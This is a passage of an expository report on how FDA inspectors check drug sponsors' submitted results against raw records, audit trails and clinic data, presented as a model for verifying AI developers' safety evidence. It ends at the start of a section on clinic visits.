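# FDA inspection of raw data and what it suggests for checking AI developers' safety evidence

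## Drug applications, original records and the right to inspect them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States, but the company, known as the sponsor, runs the supporting studies or pays others to run them. The sponsor makes the medicine, arranges the animal experiments, pays for the trials in patients, and sends the FDA an application reporting the results. FDA scientists review the application. FDA inspectors visit some of the factories, laboratories and clinics behind it and compare what the sponsor reported with the records people made there at the time, such as instrument files, patients' charts and notebook pages.

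The sponsor gains from approval, produces the evidence for it, and condenses that evidence before a reviewer sees it. Results can be misleading even if none are invented, because someone has to decide which patients to leave out of an average, which failed measurements to attribute to equipment error, and which of two runs to report. Most of these decisions are defensible, but a reviewer can't easily tell from a table of results which ones are not.

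Reviewers of AI systems face a similar difficulty. A developer tests its own model and publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outside readers see a percentage but not the test runs the company used to calculate it. According to AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment*, which outlines FDA's methods and draws parallels with AI governance, the digital market has only piecemeal assessment before sale. The paper's examples are app stores, government purchasing and FDA's oversight of medical software. The arrangements for drugs are much older and more detailed.

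### What the sponsor sends

A new-drug application (NDA) is a very large file. The federal regulation that governs it, eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, requires a summary, five or six technical sections, tabulations of patient data, certain individual patient forms and the proposed label. The summary should be about as detailed as a scientific journal article. The technical sections cover the drug's chemistry and manufacture, its effects in animals, its absorption and clearance in the human body, the clinical trials, the statistics and, for drugs against infections, microbiology. The sponsor must report every investigation of the drug that it sponsored, including controlled trials that it abandoned or has not finished.

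Much of this material starts outside the sponsor's offices. Physicians at hospitals and clinics examine the trial patients. Contract manufacturers may make the tablets, and contract research organizations, which sponsors hire to run studies or analyse samples, may do much of the remaining work. The sponsor's staff then assemble the reports. The sponsor must name the contract facilities and list the trial duties it has handed over.

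A generic drug application (an abbreviated new drug application, or ANDA) is shorter because its sponsor relies on FDA's earlier approval of another company's drug. Under eCFR's *Content and format of an ANDA*, the sponsor must ordinarily show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route of administration as that drug, and that the two are bioequivalent. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines bioequivalence as the absence of a significant difference in the rate and extent to which the active ingredient becomes available where the drug acts. For most tablets, a laboratory tests this by measuring the active ingredient in the blood of volunteers who take both products.

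An entire generic application can therefore depend on one study, so a sponsor may be tempted to repeat the study until it succeeds and file only the success. With *Requirements for Submission of Bioequivalence Data* (2009), FDA began to require data from all the bioequivalence studies a sponsor conducts on the formulation it submits. The sponsor still has to send a complete report only for the study it relies on. A summary report is enough for the others unless FDA has concerns and asks for more.

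| Evidence | Who produces it | What FDA receives in the file | What stays with the site or the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing and quality tests | The sponsor's factory or a contract manufacturer | Methods, specifications, test results, production records for certain batches | Instrument files, notebooks, logs of changes, records of repeated tests |
| Animal safety studies | The sponsor's laboratory or a contract laboratory | Study reports and, for many studies, datasets | Worksheets, specimens, instrument output |
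| Trials in patients | Physicians at hospitals and clinics, often with a contract research organization | Study reports, data on each patient, forms for patients who died or dropped out because of an adverse event | Medical charts, laboratory reports, consent forms, most of the other patient forms |
| Bioequivalence studies | Often a contract research organization | A complete report of the main study, complete or summary reports of the rest | Volunteers' records, instrument files, reserve samples of the tested products |

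Reserve samples, portions of the product that a laboratory keeps so that someone can later check its identity, were introduced after the generic-drug fraud of 1989. FDA can also ask any sponsor for enough of the drug to perform each test in the application three times. This lets its chemists repeat a purity test, but FDA has to depend on the records for a two-year trial in several thousand patients, which nobody can repeat.

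### Why patient-level data are not the original records

FDA reviewers receive data on each patient in the main trials supporting a new drug, not just averages. Sponsors must include these data in their tabulations and generally send them as electronic datasets. A reviewer can use them to recompute the sponsor's results, try a different statistical method, or spot that the patients at one clinic look oddly alike.

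Suppose, though, that a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure and writes 162 in the chart. A coordinator copying the reading to the case report form (the sponsor's questionnaire for that patient) types 152 instead. Programmers move the number from the form into a database, then into a standard tabulation, and then into an analysis dataset, where a statistician averages it with several hundred others. The reviewer can check every later step without finding the error, because every file from the form onward contains 152 and only the chart has 162. The reviewer would also miss the change if the coordinator had typed 152 on purpose to make the drug look better.

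Standard formats help FDA review study data, but they don't show whether the data are genuine. Sponsors follow the specifications in FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2026), which the agency revises frequently. In the December 2025 edition, FDA recommended that sponsors add a reviewer's guide explaining how the datasets relate to the study report. It also described the automatic checks on incoming files, such as whether a study has a file giving its start date and whether the required datasets are under the correct labels. An invented blood pressure reading would pass those checks as easily as a measured one. Analysis datasets are further removed from the original records, since FDA's *All Data Standards* describes their format as a way to derive information from data that a trial has already captured.

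Federal rules dating from 1978 define "raw data" for animal and laboratory safety studies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2022) applies the term to worksheets, records, memoranda and notes, or exact copies of them, that result from original observations and activities in the study and are needed to reconstruct and evaluate the study report. A note that a technician restarted an instrument halfway through may count as raw data, because nobody could otherwise tell why there are two sets of readings. In patient trials, the corresponding records include the chart and the laboratory's own report. Summary data are the tables, averages and conclusions that people draw from such records.

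The term "raw data" is not used consistently. When the European Medicines Agency launched a two-year pilot to review data on individual patients, Citeline's *EMA To See If Reviewing Patient-Level Data Can Speed Up Drug Evaluations* called those datasets "raw data", although by the stricter definition they are copies. Original records are also not always left out of submissions. For animal medicines, FDA wants sponsors to include the raw data with their full study reports.

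For human drugs, the head of the reviewing division can demand more patient forms and tabulations. If the sponsor takes more than 30 days to supply them, FDA may, under the eCFR, treat the late answer as a major amendment and extend the review. That gives the sponsor a commercial reason to be prompt. But these requests do not get FDA the patient's chart, and another copy of the form would contain the same 152.

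### Data integrity and the audit trail

Once inspectors have the original record, they have to judge whether to believe it. They look for what FDA calls data integrity, which *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) defines as the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data. (CGMP, or current good manufacturing practice, is the body of rules for drug factories and their laboratories.) Under the guidance, records should also be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, a list usually abbreviated to ALCOA.

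A record is attributable if it identifies the person who did the work, which is why FDA objects to analysts sharing a login. It is legible if later readers can read it. A contemporaneous record is made as the work is done, so an analyst may not write a weight on scrap paper, copy it into the notebook and throw the scrap away. An original record is the first one made, though a true copy is acceptable if it preserves the content and meaning. A paper printout can fail this test. Some instruments save results as files that a chemist can reprocess, but a printout is fixed and may omit a contaminant if it shows only part of the spectrum. Accuracy is the hardest of the five to judge from a record alone, and the other four exist largely so that somebody can check it.

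The number 23 is meaningless without a unit, so FDA also expects firms to keep each number's context (the unit, time, analyst and instrument) for as long as they keep the number.

The guidance is not binding, but it explains regulations that are, including a requirement that laboratory records contain complete data from all tests. A firm may reject a failing result if an investigation finds a scientifically sound reason and the firm documents it. The batch record must still include the original result and the investigation.

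Audit trails let an inspector find out whether a laboratory has kept to this. An audit trail is a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record of who created, changed or deleted data. For example, a tablet might have to contain between 95 and 105 percent of its labelled dose. At 9:10 an analyst tests a sample and gets 93.8 percent. At 9:40 the analyst deletes the file, and at 10:05 tests a second sample from the same batch and gets 96.1. The laboratory reports 96.1, the sponsor puts that figure in its application, and an inspector who asks for the record behind it finds a genuine instrument file. The submitted figure has factual integrity, in the narrow sense that it matches an original record. It lacks contextual integrity, because the laboratory left out a failure that appears in the surrounding records. The laboratory's data are therefore incomplete and do not meet the 2018 guidance's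 definition of data integrity. The inspector learns of the failure only by opening the audit trail and finding the 9:40 deletion.

FDA calls this practice testing into compliance and prohibits it, because a bad batch can eventually pass if it is tested enough times. If a batch passes a test with probability *p*, and repeated tests are independent, the chance of at least one pass in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A batch that passes only 30 percent of the time has about an 83 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A reviewer who sees one passing result without knowing how many attempts preceded it therefore learns very little about the batch.

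Laboratories have found less obvious ways to hide unfavorable results than deleting a file. One is to run the real sample during the warm-up tests that check whether an instrument is working, then begin the official test only if the sample looks likely to pass. A laboratory could also stop a run that starts to go badly. FDA therefore expects audit trails to capture aborted and incomplete runs, and expects the firm to investigate and justify them.

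An audit trail is useful only if the analyst cannot edit it and someone reads it. The guidance recommends that the person with administrator rights over a system be independent of the people responsible for its contents. It also recommends that whoever reviews a record review the changes to it, much as reviewers of paper records looked at crossings-out.

The 2018 guidance concerns manufacturing. FDA's draft guidance *Data Integrity for In Vivo Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Studies* (2024) applies the same five expectations to studies of how drugs reach the blood. The sponsor remains responsible for the data even when a contractor does all the testing. The draft also distinguishes data integrity from data quality, which is whether data meet the applicable standards and suit their purpose. A badly designed study can have flawless records, and an inspector who compares the report with those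 records will find nothing wrong.

### Section 704 and the inspector's visit

FDA's right to see these records comes mainly from section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, allows inspectors who present credentials and a written notice to enter a drug factory, warehouse or similar establishment at reasonable times. In places that make or hold drugs, they may inspect everything bearing on whether a product violates the law, including records, files and processes. This power does not cover financial data, prices, most sales and personnel data, or research data other than the kinds the Act makes reportable, such as research on new drugs.

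That language suits a factory better than a hospital clinic or a statistician's office. In 2022 Congress added a paragraph on bioresearch inspections, which check the conduct and reporting of studies. The paragraph covers the sponsor, its contractors, the ethics boards that oversee research on people, and anyone else who conducts a relevant study. Inspections extend to all records of how they carried out the study, what results they got and how they analysed them. Those who hold the records must let inspectors copy them and give access to any electronic system used to store, process, analyse or transfer them. Inspectors can therefore examine the systems themselves as well as files exported from them. According to FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025), the amendment clarified the agency's authority, and the statute itself provides that the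 change should not be read to imply that FDA lacked the power before.

FDA can also request records without visiting a site. Section 704 requires drug makers and bioresearch sites to supply, at their own expense, any records that an inspector could examine on site, "in advance of or in lieu of an inspection". FDA must describe the records it wants and give a reason. Where appropriate, it may use the records to satisfy the requirement for a preapproval inspection, which is a visit to a site named in a pending application. Remote requests save time and money and let inspectors arrive prepared. But the firm selects the files it sends, while an inspector at the laboratory's own computer can see files the firm didn't mention.

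The 2022 paragraph leaves in place the existing legal limits on disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. FDA reads these limits as still protecting the records once it has them, so a firm may have to show an inspector a process that the agency could not then reveal to a competitor.

Section 301 of the Act prohibits refusing an entry or inspection that section 704 authorizes. Since 2012, section 501 has also treated a drug as adulterated, and therefore unlawful to sell, if the owner or operator of the factory delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit it. The more immediate threat to a sponsor still waiting for approval is that FDA may turn down its application if it does not let inspectors see the relevant facilities and records. Obstruction can have consequences even if a firm lets inspectors in, and FDA refers manufacturers to separate guidance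 on what counts as delaying, denying, limiting or refusing an inspection.

At the end of a visit, the inspector discusses the findings with management and leaves a written list of any objectionable ones, known as Form 483. The statute's provision for a written report concerns filth, decomposition and insanitary conditions, but the form is used more widely, and an entry may well concern a deleted chromatogram. The entries are the inspector's observations, not a final ruling by the agency, and the list need not be exhaustive. The firm has no legal duty to reply, but FDA encourages a written response within 15 business days and will generally consider a timely one before deciding what to do next.

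FDA then classifies the inspection and publishes the result. "No action indicated" means the inspector found nothing objectionable, or nothing serious enough to pursue. "Voluntary action indicated" means the inspector found objectionable conditions, but FDA does not intend to take or recommend regulatory action and leaves the firm to correct them. "Official action indicated" means FDA staff recommend regulatory or administrative action. The classification describes the site's compliance. FDA decides separately whether its reviewers can still rely on a particular study from that site, and a site can have serious faults in its record-keeping without having falsified the figures in any one application.

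## Preapproval inspections: comparing submitted results with laboratory records

After receiving a drug application, FDA has about two months to decide whether to inspect the factories and laboratories named in it. These preapproval inspections follow a set of instructions called Compliance Program 7346.832. The current version, FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), came out on June 29, 2026 and took effect on August 10. It covers the sites that make and test human drugs, while separate programmes cover trials in patients.

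Suppose a sponsor applies to sell a generic blood-pressure tablet that releases its drug slowly over a day. A contract factory makes the tablets and tests them in its own laboratory. FDA inspected the factory three years ago, when it made only ordinary tablets.

### Deciding whether to visit

A team of reviewers and inspection staff assesses the risks by considering how complicated the product and its manufacture are and looking up the factory's past inspections, recalls, complaints and reports of defective products. They also compare the work the factory would do on the new drug with the work FDA has already inspected there. This comparison counts against the invented factory, because nobody from FDA has seen it make a slow-release tablet. Doubts about the accuracy of the submitted data can also trigger a visit.

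FDA does not inspect a factory if it already knows enough about it. Otherwise, the team considers whether it could answer its questions another way, such as by requesting records or reading a foreign regulator's inspection report. If so, FDA collects that material and sends inspectors only if questions remain.

Most of the 2026 changes concern this decision. FDA added text on risk, a flow diagram and a section on alternatives to a visit, according to Eglovitch's *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections* (2026). The instructions for auditing data are almost the same as in FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2022). Factories now send their replies to inspection findings to FDA's drug center, where the reviewers work, rather than to a division of the inspection office. More changes may follow, since FDA's leaders argued for an overhaul of inspections in August 2026, according to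 *This Week at FDA*, a news column of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

When the reviewers request a visit, they have to justify it and describe the risks that worry them. If the inspection office objects, the two offices settle the matter together. A manufacturing assessor then gathers concerns from the whole review team and sends them in writing to the lead inspector. Before drawing up a plan, the lead inspector also studies the manufacturing part of the application and the findings of earlier inspections. For the slow-release tablet, the reviewers might write that one batch's strength is close to the lower limit and that its dissolution results look oddly uniform. The inspectors would then know which numbers to check first.

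FDA may notify a factory before an inspection. It will do so if inspectors need to see the drug being made, since the factory may have to rearrange its schedule, and for new drugs it then aims to give at least 60 days' notice. But it reserves the right to inspect at any time during the review, with or without notice. Notice gives a dishonest laboratory time to alter its records, although a working audit trail should preserve evidence of the changes.

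### What inspectors cover

A data integrity audit is one of the inspectors' four objectives. They do it on every visit, however good the factory's history, and investigate further if they find problems.

| Objective | What inspectors check | When they cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Readiness for commercial manufacturing | Whether the factory can reliably make the drug at full scale | On every visit: how the factory handled problems and changes during development, and whether its proposed process is feasible and justified. Depending on risk: sampling, contamination controls, and procedures for releasing batches and investigating failures |
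| 2. Conformance to application | Whether the factory's methods, equipment and batch records match the sponsor's description | On every visit |
| 3. Data integrity audit | Whether raw data at the site support the submitted results, and whether anything is missing | On every visit, in a depth that depends on the findings |
| 4. Commitment to quality in pharmaceutical development | Whether managers oversee and properly resource the development of drugs | On the first preapproval inspection, periodically afterwards, and after major changes in management, corporate structure or the quality system |

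Companies often adjust a process as they move from small batches to large ones, and FDA tells inspectors not to treat such adjustments alone as violations. Inspectors list a weakness in how a firm manages development as a finding only if they can link it to a breach of the manufacturing rules.

Checking conformance to the application overlaps with the data audit. Inspectors watch the production line and compare it, and the detailed batch records, with the sponsor's description. They pay particular attention to the biobatch, which supplied the tablets for the bioequivalence study. If the factory made it by a different process, or with active ingredient from another supplier, the study may be poor evidence about the tablets that patients will buy. Inspectors can check the biobatch against shipping records, equipment logs and stocks of ingredients.

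Stock records can also reveal an unreported batch. Suppose the factory received 50 kilograms of active ingredient and the application describes three batches that used 12 kilograms each. The storeroom should have 14 kilograms left, but it has 2. The missing 12 kilograms would have been enough for a fourth batch, so the inspector would want to know what happened to it.

### Choosing which results to audit

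Inspectors do not have to audit every summary in the application. They may select data that mattered in the drug's development, or choose at random from what the sponsor filed. FDA names four kinds of test as generally good candidates:

- Stability tests measure how the product changes in storage and support its expiry date.
- Dissolution tests measure how quickly a tablet releases its drug into a liquid.
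- Content uniformity tests check whether individual tablets contain about the same dose.
- Impurity tests look for unwanted substances in the active ingredient.

A bad result in any of these can be expensive. If tablets fail a stability test after 18 months in storage, the sponsor may have to accept a shorter shelf life, or make new batches and wait another 18 months.

If 2 of 40 tables are false and an inspector checks 8 at random, the chance of missing both is (32/40) × (31/39), or about 64 percent. The reviewers' written concerns improve the odds of catching a false table only if it looks strange on paper.

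Inspectors select data sets and compare the summary of each with chromatograms, spectra, notebooks and other laboratory records, on paper or on the laboratory's computers. They used to rely much more on printouts. According to McDowall, who writes about laboratory quality, FDA rewrote the programme in 2010 to focus on electronic records after its inspectors missed the fraud at Able Laboratories.

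### Factual and contextual integrity

At the invented factory, the inspectors start with the batch whose strength worried the reviewers. Its tablets must contain 95.0 to 105.0 percent of the labelled dose, and the application reports 96.8 percent. An analyst obtained this figure, the assay value, by dissolving some tablets and running the solution through a liquid chromatograph, which separates a mixture into its ingredients. A detector recorded each ingredient as a peak on a graph called a chromatogram. The area under a peak is proportional to the amount of that ingredient, so the laboratory could work out the tablets' strength by comparing their peak with that of a reference solution of known strength.

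The reference solution gave a peak area of 500,000. The analyst had diluted the tablet solution so that full-strength tablets would give the same area, but the solution gave 484,000. The inspector divides 484,000 by 500,000, gets 0.968, or 96.8% of full strength, and concludes that the sponsor reported the result correctly.

The result has factual integrity because it corresponds directly to an original record. FDA uses a very similar example, in which a chromatogram's peak area gives the assay value in the application.

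Next the inspector opens the injection sequence, the instrument's list of everything it tested in that run.

| Injection | What the laboratory tested | Result | Reported to FDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Reference solution | Instrument working normally | Not applicable |
| 6 | Tablet solution A | 93.9 percent | No |
| 7 | Tablet solution B | 94.4 percent | No |
| 8 | Tablet solution C | 96.8 percent | Yes |

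All three tablet solutions came from the same batch, and the laboratory recorded no reason in the notebook for ignoring the first two. Although nobody has deleted or altered a file, the reported result lacks contextual integrity because the sponsor left out failures that appear in the surrounding records.

FDA defines information as having contextual integrity if it supports what the sponsor submitted about the testing or manufacturing area and about related products and processes. The agency's example is a sequence that shows every sample tested and reveals no failing values. Missing test or batch records can put contextual integrity in doubt, as can unexplained losses of ingredients, like the 12 kilograms above. McDowall describes the check as assessing whether a company chose the data for its application selectively or fraudulently.

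To check factual integrity, an inspector starts from a submitted number and traces it back to a record. To check contextual integrity, the inspector starts from the site's records and looks for results that the application should have included but didn't. This is harder because nothing in the application shows where to look. A laboratory that ran every test three times and reported only the best result could pass the factual check on every number it submitted.

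There may still be an innocent explanation, such as the analyst diluting solutions A and B incorrectly. Whether the laboratory was entitled to disregard the results depends on what it did when it saw them.

### Out-of-specification results and repeated testing

The 93.9 and 94.4 are out-of-specification results, meaning they fall outside the limits set in the application, in an official standard or by the manufacturer. The factory must investigate any such result, even if it rejects the batch, because the same fault may have affected other batches. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes a two-phase investigation.

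In the first phase, the laboratory looks for its own mistakes. The analyst should keep the tested solutions so that a supervisor can examine them or inject them again. If solution A measures 93.9 again, a temporary instrument fault is a less likely explanation. If the supervisor finds clear evidence of a laboratory error, the laboratory can invalidate the result and replace it with a retest result, but it must keep the original data and record the explanation.

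If the supervisor finds no clear error, the factory begins a full investigation. Its quality unit, the department that decides whether to release a batch, reviews how workers made the batch and took the samples. It may order retests of the original sample, often by a second analyst, or tests of more samples from the batch.

FDA inspectors have found firms that test into compliance, repeating a test until the batch passes and disregarding the failures. If the batch passes a single test with probability *p*, then *n* independent tests all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.3, that chance is about 83 percent with five tests and 97 percent with ten.

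A pass rate of 0.3 is realistic for a substandard batch. Suppose the tablets contain 94.5 percent of the labelled dose, and the method's random errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A single test will then give 95.0 percent or more about 31 percent of the time.

Repeated testing also makes a reported pass much weaker evidence that a batch is good. Suppose a good batch passes 99 percent of the time and a bad one 30 percent. If a laboratory tests once, a pass is 3.3 times as likely from the good batch as from the bad one. If it tests up to five times and reports only a pass, the good batch will almost certainly produce one and the bad batch will do so 83 percent of the time, which lowers the ratio to about 1.2.

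The formula assumes independent tests, but real retests often share an instrument, a reference solution or an analyst. If a shared fault makes every result too low, further attempts will help less than the formula suggests. Testing into compliance works best for batches near the limit. It does little for a batch at 85 percent strength if the method is accurate, because *p* is then close to zero.

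FDA expects laboratories to set the maximum number of retests in advance, in a written procedure, and not to change it after seeing the results. If the laboratory finds no error in the original test, it should report all the results, passing and failing, and the quality unit should consider them all when deciding whether to release the batch.

Averages can hide failures too. FDA gives the example of a drug that must contain 90 to 110 percent of its labelled amount. Results of 89, 90 and 91 percent average 90, which passes, but the two retests tend to confirm the first result, that the drug is weak. Results of 80, 85 and 105 also average 90, but vary so much that they may be unreliable. In both cases the factory should judge the batch on the individual results.

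A batch can still be acceptable after an isolated failure. In another of FDA's examples, a first result of 89.5 percent is followed by seven retests, all between 98.8 and 99.1. The laboratory finds no error, but the production records look normal, the process has a good history and other tests agree with the retests. After a full investigation, the quality unit might reasonably release the batch. The laboratory with the slow-release tablets couldn't justify a release this way, because it had two failures and one pass, and it never investigated.

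### Warning signs and wider inspections

The possible signs of unreliable data that FDA lists for inspectors include unexplained repeat tests and backdating. For example, a sponsor may have promised to test stored tablets after 12 months, and a laboratory that forgot might run the test at 14 months and enter the earlier date. The instrument's own time record could show when the test was actually run.

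Laboratories may also reuse a result from one batch for another, or record a passing result without doing a test. An inspector might find the same chromatogram supporting the results for two batches in the first case and no chromatogram in the second. Some firms keep particular lots out of the stability programme to avoid submitting failures. Every stability result they file can then be genuine, so an inspector would need to compare the lots in the programme with the lots the factory made. If a test method is loosely written, an analyst can also adjust the procedure or the data analysis until the result passes.

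Other signs are physical, such as correction fluid on an original record, or tablets from a bioequivalence study that differ in colour, shape or embossing from the reserve samples. If the work looks beyond the factory's capability, inspectors should also check production records to see whether a subcontractor unknown to FDA, a "shadow factory", is making the batches.

Inspectors should investigate warning signs, though some discrepancies will turn out to be clerical errors. They should identify the staff involved, establish what they did or failed to do, and find out whether the firm has corrected the problem. They also have to determine whether the sponsor left out data that the application should have included.

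If inspectors find a pattern of unreliable data, the lead inspector should consider extending the visit to drugs the factory already sells, because the same analysts and computers may well have produced the data for those drugs. Unreliable data for other products suggest a problem with everything made at the site. The inspection office should then consider recommending a further inspection to find out how far the problem extends, or asking the drug center to consider the Application Integrity Policy, under which FDA can suspend its review of a firm's applications.

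### From the findings to a recommendation

At the end of the tablet factory visit, the inspectors would put the two unreported failures on Form 483, the list of findings they leave with management. FDA tells them to include unexplained gaps in an analytical sequence, a pattern of improperly disregarding results, and unjustified decisions not to report data. The lead inspector tells the office's preapproval manager about any concerns within two business days. The inspectors then write a longer report, in which they should state whether their findings cast doubt on the submitted data and, if possible, which data.

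Within 20 business days of the visit, and before FDA's decision deadline, the preapproval manager recommends either approving the application or withholding approval. Grounds for withholding approval include misrepresented data, failing results that the firm left out without good reason, major differences between the batches used in studies and those described elsewhere in the application, and refusal of an inspection. Unfinished validation of the full-scale process is not sufficient grounds on its own, but the factory must show that the process works consistently before distributing the drug.

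Manufacturing assessors at the drug center make the final recommendation about the factory. They read the inspection report and the firm's reply, and may change the recommendation if the firm corrects the problem in time. Otherwise they can defer the matter to the next round of review, and FDA may need to visit again to confirm the corrections.

Inspection findings can also change what FDA approves. In one of the programme's examples, inspectors find dissolution data that the sponsor did not submit, and reviewers use the data to request a new dissolution limit. In another, inspectors at an ingredient factory find overwritten data and testing into compliance, and reviewers have to decide whether the application needs additional studies. In the case of the slow-release tablet, inspectors can establish that the laboratory withheld two failures, but reviewers have to decide how much those failures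 matter to the case for approval.

### When FDA relies on records or foreign regulators

FDA can sometimes do without a visit. FDA's *Alternative Tools* (2025) names several circumstances that favour this:

- FDA or a trusted foreign regulator has inspected the factory before, and the new drug involves the same or sufficiently similar work.
- Records or video can settle the particular risks in the application.
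- Patients urgently need the drug.
- Inspectors can't travel to the site.

FDA decides whether to visit a factory or use an alternative, and it does not intend to grant firms' requests to avoid a visit. Where an alternative is suitable, FDA intends to give priority to factories in the United States.

A factory must comply with an FDA records request. It may have 15 business days to reply, or 30 if it has to translate the documents, though FDA can set a shorter deadline. FDA can also ask to watch operations by live video and view records through screen sharing, but the factory can decline. An inadequate reply or a refusal to take part by video may delay FDA's decision on the application.

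FDA also has agreements that let it use inspection reports from regulators in the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In 2021 testimony, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, said that FDA had judged inspections by certain European regulators equivalent to its own. These regulators' reports can show whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice and whether the inspectors saw the kind of work described in the new application. But as of September 2025, FDA had not recognized any foreign preapproval inspection under these agreements. A European report might show that the tablet factory runs a good laboratory, but it would probably not show whether 96.8 percent was the first result or the third.

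FDA used these alternatives more during the COVID-19 pandemic. GAO found that by November 2024 FDA was still using foreign regulators' reports in place of its own inspections but had cut back on remote assessments. In the 2026 programme, FDA allows records requests to replace a preapproval inspection but stresses that remote assessments "are not the same as an inspection". Remote assessments don't satisfy a separate legal requirement to inspect registered drug factories.

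If FDA had asked the tablet factory for the chromatogram behind the 96.8 percent, it would have received a genuine file showing that figure. A better request would have covered the entire injection sequence, the audit trail and any investigations, but FDA would have had to think of all this beforehand. An inspector at the laboratory can notice a second instrument, ask the analyst what it is for and look at its files that afternoon. Correction fluid and missing production equipment are also easier to spot in person. FDAnews reported that advocacy groups such as Public Citizen have called remote records reviews a poor substitute for visits.

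FDA has sent warning letters to two makers of active ingredients in China for refusing its requests for records, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*.

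## Bioresearch monitoring: checking studies against patient and laboratory records

FDA uses its bioresearch monitoring programme (BIMO) to check the hospitals where patients took the drug and the laboratories that tested it on rats. BIMO inspectors compare study results with patients' charts, animal records and laboratory files. The programme is separate from preapproval inspections, whose inspectors don't visit these sites.

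### Industrial Bio-Test and the animal laboratories

In the 1970s FDA inspectors found that some laboratories had run animal safety studies so poorly that the data were unreliable. The best-known offender was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an American contract laboratory. According to a blog post by OnePointe Solutions, a laboratory supplier, Adrian Gross of FDA kept finding the abbreviation TBD in the laboratory's raw data and later learned that it stood for "too badly decomposed". A pathologist can learn little about tumours from a decomposed rat, and someone reading only the summary tables might never learn how many rats had decomposed before they were examined.

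By the same account, the laboratory shredded many documents in 1977, and FDA found that 618 of the 867 studies it audited (71 percent) were invalid. A grand jury indicted the laboratory's president and several other executives in 1981, and convictions followed in 1983. FDA surveyed other laboratories and found similar problems, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a training page from a professional body for research quality.

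FDA set up its bioresearch monitoring (BIMO) programme in 1977. In December 1978 it published the good laboratory practice rules, which took effect in June 1979. The rules require a laboratory to put a study director in charge of each study, keep its raw data and specimens in an archive, and have a quality assurance unit whose staff are independent of the people doing the study. The unit inspects the work in progress, reviews the final report, and keeps a master schedule of the laboratory's studies.

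FDA aims to inspect each laboratory about every two years, according to its current instructions for these visits, *Good Laboratory Practice (Nonclinical Laboratories)* (2025). Inspectors normally arrive at commercial laboratories unannounced. They obtain the master schedule and audit at least one completed study, comparing the final report with the study plan, the raw data and the stored specimens. They also follow a sample of animals from arrival to the final examination of their tissues, starting with the untreated group and the group on the highest dose. For example, if a technician recorded a lump on one rat, the inspector can look for it in the autopsy notes, find the tissue slide in the archive, and check that the pathologist's diagnosis is in the report.

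FDA will not consider a study from a laboratory that refuses an inspection, and it treats refusal to hand over the master schedule as refusal of the whole inspection. Without the schedule, an inspector would see only the studies the laboratory chose to mention. Inspectors who find suspicious records that they can't copy or review immediately may put them under an official seal.

### Whom FDA inspects

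BIMO now covers much more than animal laboratories. The figures below come from FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* and cover human drugs, biological products, medical devices and animal medicines.

| Who | What inspectors compare | Inspections classified, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical investigators, the physicians who run a trial at a clinic | Charts, laboratory reports and consent forms with the trial's written plan and the submitted data | 609 |
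| Sponsors and contract research organizations | Oversight of clinics and handling of data with the sponsor's own plans, and electronic records with the submitted data | 99 |
| Sponsor-investigators, who both start and run a trial | The same records as for clinical investigators and sponsors | 10 |
| Bioequivalence clinics and laboratories | Volunteers' records, instrument files and audit trails with the submitted study | 137 |
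| Animal and other nonclinical laboratories | Study plan, raw data and specimens with the final report | 44 |
| Ethics boards | Minutes, membership lists and reviews with the rules that protect participants | 86 |
| Companies with drugs already on sale | Side-effect reports and risk-management programmes with the company's legal duties | 91 |

Inspections of ethics boards do more to protect patients than to protect data. Inspectors commonly find that meeting minutes lack the detail to show who attended or how members voted. That is a reason to doubt the board's supervision of a trial, but not the data the trial collected, such as blood pressure readings.

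FDA also inspects abroad, since a trial in Poland or India may supply data critical to an American approval. It generally follows the same procedures there as at home.

### Choosing the clinics

FDA can approve a drug without inspecting any clinics. It usually inspects some if the drug has a new active ingredient, or if the sponsor of an approved drug wants to add a new dose, use or group of patients, according to a training talk for clinical investigators (Alfaro, 2024, *FDA’s Good Clinical Practice Compliance Review for NDAs and BLAs*). Major departures from the trial plan can also prompt an inspection.

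The drug center's Office of Scientific Investigations works with reviewers and statisticians to choose which clinics to inspect. It uses a site-selection tool that calculates a total risk for each clinic from six inputs: enrolment, the efficacy outcome at the clinic, complaints, the number of serious adverse events (such as deaths and hospital stays), protocol deviations (the number of departures from the trial's written plan), and the time since FDA's last inspection. Sponsors submit some of these data and the office adds its own.

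Enrolment and outcome matter because together they determine how much one clinic can change a trial's result. Suppose 60 of a trial's 600 patients attend one clinic, where the drug improves symptom scores by 8 points more than a placebo. At the other clinics, the difference is only 2 points. If every clinic gives the drug to half its patients, the overall difference is (60 × 8 + 540 × 2) / 600, or 2.6 points, and the one clinic accounts for nearly a third of it with a tenth of the patients.

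The tool counts deviations without judging how serious they are. A clinic that saw twenty patients one day late would have more deviations than a clinic that once let a doctor learn who was on the placebo, though the doctor's knowledge could do far more damage to the results. Staff also consider how significant the deviations were, how much each clinic influenced the result, and any problems the sponsor has raised, such as a clinic's early closure. They choose two or three clinics per trial on average, so most clinics in a large trial receive no visit.

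### A visit to a clinic

For a routine visit, the inspector usually contacts the clinic up to five days ahead to find out where the records are and how to get into the computer systems. If FDA is following up on a complaint, the inspector generally arrives unannounced.

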